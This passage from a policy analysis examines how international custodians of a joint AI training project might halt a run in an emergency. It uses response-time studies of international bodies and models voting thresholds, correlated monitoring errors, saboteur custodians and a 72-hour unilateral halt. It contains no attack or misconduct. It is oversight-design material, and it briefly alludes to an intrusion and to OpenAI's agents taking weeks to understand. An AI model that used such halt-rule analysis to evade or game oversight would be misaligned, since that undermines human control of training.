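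The ten elected members also mattered, although they have no veto. The same increase in disagreement among them cut the rate by about 35%, and in most models this effect did not fade. When four or more elected members were allied with the country in conflict, the conflict reached the agenda about three times as fast as when none were. The permanent members always need some of the elected members' votes to set the agenda. A custodian with 2% of the chips could likewise matter a great deal if the project needed its vote to form a majority.

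Backing from national leaders seems to speed up agreement less once a crisis has begun. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, followed 2,139 EU laws and proposals from 1999 to 2024 and recorded which ones national leaders had named as priorities at their summits. Being named as a priority sped a law up, mainly in the early part of the negotiations. Laws dealing with a crisis also passed faster than others, but the leaders' backing did not speed them up further. Two packages of laws from the euro crisis took 405 and 545 days, three to eight months less than the average of 639. That is a large reduction for a law, but still far too slow for halting a training run the same day.

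### Preparation

Comparing how one body responded to different emergencies is a better way to judge the effect of preparation, because its members and voting rules stay much the same. In January 1991 the IEA's members began releasing oil on the day the bombing of Iraq started, because they had approved each country's share six days earlier. In 2026 they had no such plan for the war in the Gulf and took 11 days to agree.

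This doesn't prove that preparation caused the difference. Governments find it easier to prepare together when they already agree, and in 1991 they also had five months' warning of a war. But preparation is the one explanation custodians can act on directly, since they can't make the United States and China agree.

Standing arrangements for emergencies can reduce scrutiny, though. In *Time frames*, Eijking (2026) studied the rapid response mechanisms of the WHO and the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. These speed up monitoring and reaction by relying on standard procedures, large uniform datasets and experts already within the organisation. They leave less room for consultation and argument among different experts, which risks weakening the checks on overconfidence. An AI project that relied on similar methods might, within an hour, produce a confident assessment that nobody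 outside the team had questioned.

### Hardt's interviews with 50 ambassadors

Hardt thinks personal ties explain much of the difference between the four regional organisations. Hardt interviewed 50 of their ambassadors and asked how often they talked to one another outside formal meetings.

| Organisation | Average time to start an operation | Informal contacts per week | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
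| African Union | 3.84 months | 6.60 | 2 a month |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 months | 6.20 | 2 a month |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe | 4.49 months | 6.22 | 1 a week |
| European Union | 6.17 months | 5.38 | At least 2 a week |

The EU's ambassadors had the most formal meetings, the fewest informal contacts and the slowest operations. One diplomat said they saw so much of each other at work that they wanted new faces in the evening. Across the four organisations, about 91% of the ambassadors said friendships with colleagues mattered significantly to their decisions, particularly in a crisis, and about 85% said their most important negotiations took place outside formal meetings.

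Hardt argues that people who trust each other share information sooner, including how far their governments would really go. When Cyprus held up an EU mission against pirates because it might involve cooperation with NATO, the Cypriot representative worked out a compromise with a friend from an Eastern European country. In March 2008, after Colombian troops raided a rebel base in Ecuador, the OAS took four days to reach a consensus that included both countries. It sent a commission to investigate, which reported back in 13 days.

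Hardt found that friendships between ambassadors did not follow political alliances, which suggests that they do not form just because the ambassadors' countries already agree. For example, the Serbian and Dutch ambassadors in Vienna were close despite the bitterness between their governments over the massacre at Srebrenica.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the anecdotes. It covers only four organisations, and the difference between the EU's average and the others' is not statistically significant by the usual standard (0.08, against 0.05). The number of informal contacts differs by little more than one a week. The Global Observatory's review of Hardt's book on this research also objects that the book does not allow for differences between missions. Governments are likely to think harder about sending a large armed force than a few civilian advisers. Hardt also measures the time until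 people arrive on the ground, which combines two stages that *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* would time separately, making the decision and carrying it out. A shortage of troops or aircraft could account for weeks of delay unrelated to friendship.

Still, personal ties could plausibly help in the first hour of an AI emergency. The ambassadors described a friend as someone they could call late in the evening to clear up a point, and a duty officer with a puzzling alert at 2 a.m. needs someone like that. Custodians could build these ties cheaply by having their staff train together and spend a few months in each other's offices.

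### Whether time pressure frees officials to act

In an emergency, governments have less time to supervise their officials, so officials might gain more freedom. Some of Hardt's evidence supports this. About half the time, an ambassador's first call after a crisis went to a trusted colleague from another country rather than to anyone at home.

*COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* found that organisations with more staff were more likely to take on wider tasks and new policy tools during the pandemic. Whether the staff also had formal power to set the agenda made no clear difference in the main analysis, although it did in an alternative version. Staff and expertise may therefore matter as much as legal authority when an organisation has to improvise.

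*International authority and the emergency problematique* argues that in crises both officials and bodies made up of governments have bent the legal limits of their authority. The US government did something similar when it applied an export rule to Fable 5. In an AI emergency, a frightened official might therefore order a halt that the treaty did not clearly allow, and a government with a large stake in the project might stretch its own authority in the same way to restart the chips.

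Organisations had months to expand their work during the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about decisions made in an hour. Giving officials more freedom also doesn't make them willing to use it. The IEA's staff, for example, had full authority to find that the 7% threshold had been met in 2026, but the agency's announcement mentions no such finding. Custodians would be unwise to count on officials using all the authority they have.

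### How many custodians it should take to stop a run

However well custodians prepare, they still have to choose between missing more dangers and halting more often by mistake.

Suppose that each of five custodians has a 70% chance of spotting a real danger and a 2% chance each week of raising a false alarm, all independently. If any one of them can stop the run, the chance that all five miss a real danger and the run continues is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

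| Custodians needed to halt | Real dangers missed | Weeks with a false halt | Chance of a false halt in a 14-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.2% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 2 of 5 | 3.1% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | Under 0.01% | 0.1% |

These are the numbers needed to stop a run, so "2 of 5" here matches a rule that training can continue only if at least four of the five take part.

Requiring two custodians looks like the best compromise, but that depends on how bad a missed danger would be. Suppose a real danger arises in one week in 100. Over 10,000 weeks, requiring two custodians instead of one would miss about three more dangers and avoid about 910 false halts, or roughly 320 false halts avoided for each extra danger missed. Requiring three instead of two would miss about 13 more dangers and avoid only 37 false halts, or about three for each extra danger missed.

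Requiring three is hard to defend on these figures, since it would make sense only if missing a danger were no worse than three false halts. Choosing between one and two is harder. If a false halt delays training by three days, 320 of them delay it by about two and a half years. A government that feared a catastrophe might accept that delay, but one that mainly wanted the project to succeed would not.

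### Shared information and bad faith

The 0.2% figure assumes that the five custodians make mistakes independently, but they would probably look at much of the same evidence. Suppose that one danger in five leaves no trace in the monitoring data they all use, and that each custodian spots 87.5% of the others. Each still spots 70% overall, but the five together miss just over 20% of dangers when any one of them can halt the run, and about 21% when three must agree. The number of votes required makes little difference here because most of the missed dangers are ones that no custodian could detect.

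If half of each custodian's false alarms come from a faulty reading that all five believe, three of them will agree on a false halt in about 1% of weeks, which is more than 100 times the rate in the table.

Custodians would do better to share their raw records at once but test the model separately, each with its own methods and staff. They would then have the same facts and be less likely to misread them in the same way. If they kept their records to themselves, each could be left with incomplete evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the explanation for the July intrusion, and neither understood it until they compared what they had.

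A custodian acting in bad faith changes the calculation in a different way. It might always vote for a halt, perhaps because its own companies are building a rival model, or never vote for one, perhaps because it expects to gain most from the finished system. The next table shows these two cases separately, with the other four custodians assumed to be honest and independent.

| Custodians needed to halt | Dangers missed if one custodian never votes to halt | Weeks with a false halt if one always does |
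|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.8% | Every week |
| 2 of 5 | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 34.8% | 0.2% |

If one custodian can halt the run alone, a dishonest one can stop it at any time. If two must agree, a dishonest custodian has to wait for an honest colleague to call for a halt by mistake, but with four colleagues that happens in nearly 8% of weeks. Requiring three protects the run well from a saboteur, but if one custodian always refuses to halt, the group misses more than a third of real dangers.

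These percentages also make bad faith look more random than it would be. A custodian that wanted to harm the project would choose when to act, for instance just before the joint model overtook its own. It could also spend the preceding week persuading a second custodian that something was wrong.

### Letting one custodian stop the run for 72 hours

A temporary halt could let a single custodian respond to a possible danger without letting it stop training for long unless a majority agrees. Suppose any of the five custodians may stop the run alone for 72 hours. After that, the halt continues only if at least three of them vote to extend it, and the custodian that called it must wait 30 days before calling another alone.

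A custodian that used this power as often as possible could stop the run for 3 days in every 33, or 9% of the time. If all five did so in turn, they could stop it for 15 days in every 33, or 45%. The length of the halt matters nearly as much as the waiting period, without which one custodian could call a new halt as soon as the last one ended and would have a standing veto.

| Length of halt, with a 30-day wait | One custodian can stop the run for | Five in turn can stop it for |
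|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2% of the time | 8% |
| 24 hours | 3% | 16% |
| 72 hours | 9% | 45% |
| 7 days | 19% | 95% |

A seven-day halt would let five uncooperative custodians end the project, though five countries that all wanted to stop it could simply leave.

Honest mistakes would waste less time than sabotage. Assuming each of the five has a 2% chance of calling a false halt in any given week, together they would call about 1.4 false halts in 100 days and lose about four days.

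The main benefit is that the other custodians get a second look while the chips are off. Suppose that after 72 hours with the evidence, each of the other four has an independent 90% chance of recognising a real danger. At least two of them must join the first to make a majority, and they would fail to do so 0.4% of the time. Nobody would spot another 0.2% of dangers in the first place, so the project would miss about 0.6% in total, compared with 16.3% if three custodians had to spot the danger before anything stopped. The 90% is a guess, and a second look would help much less if all the custodians were missing the same evidence.

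A real danger may also outlast the halt. The OAS needed four days just to agree to send investigators to Ecuador, and that was a quick consensus. OpenAI took 23 days to understand its own agents. If the custodians were still undecided after 72 hours, the chips would start again with the danger unexplained, and the one country that had seen it would have to wait a month before it could call another halt alone. Another custodian that shared its doubts could call the next halt, for three more days.

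Reversing the vote, so that the run stayed off until three custodians agreed to restart it, would protect against an unresolved danger, but it would also let one custodian stop the run for months whenever the others were divided. As a middle course, a technical panel chosen before training began could extend the halt once, for another 72 hours, if it could not explain the alert. One custodian could then stop the run for at most 6 days in 36, or 17% of the time, and could reach that limit only with an alert the panel could not explain.

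The other serious objection is that the host government might ignore the order. A government is more likely to accept a halt that ends in three days than one with no end date, but it might still refuse if it thought it was about to gain a decisive lead. The 72-hour rule includes no way to make it comply, and the other custodians could stop the run by withdrawing their parts only if the host could not train without those parts. Custodians therefore need to agree on where the weights and chips will be before they decide how many votes a halt should require.
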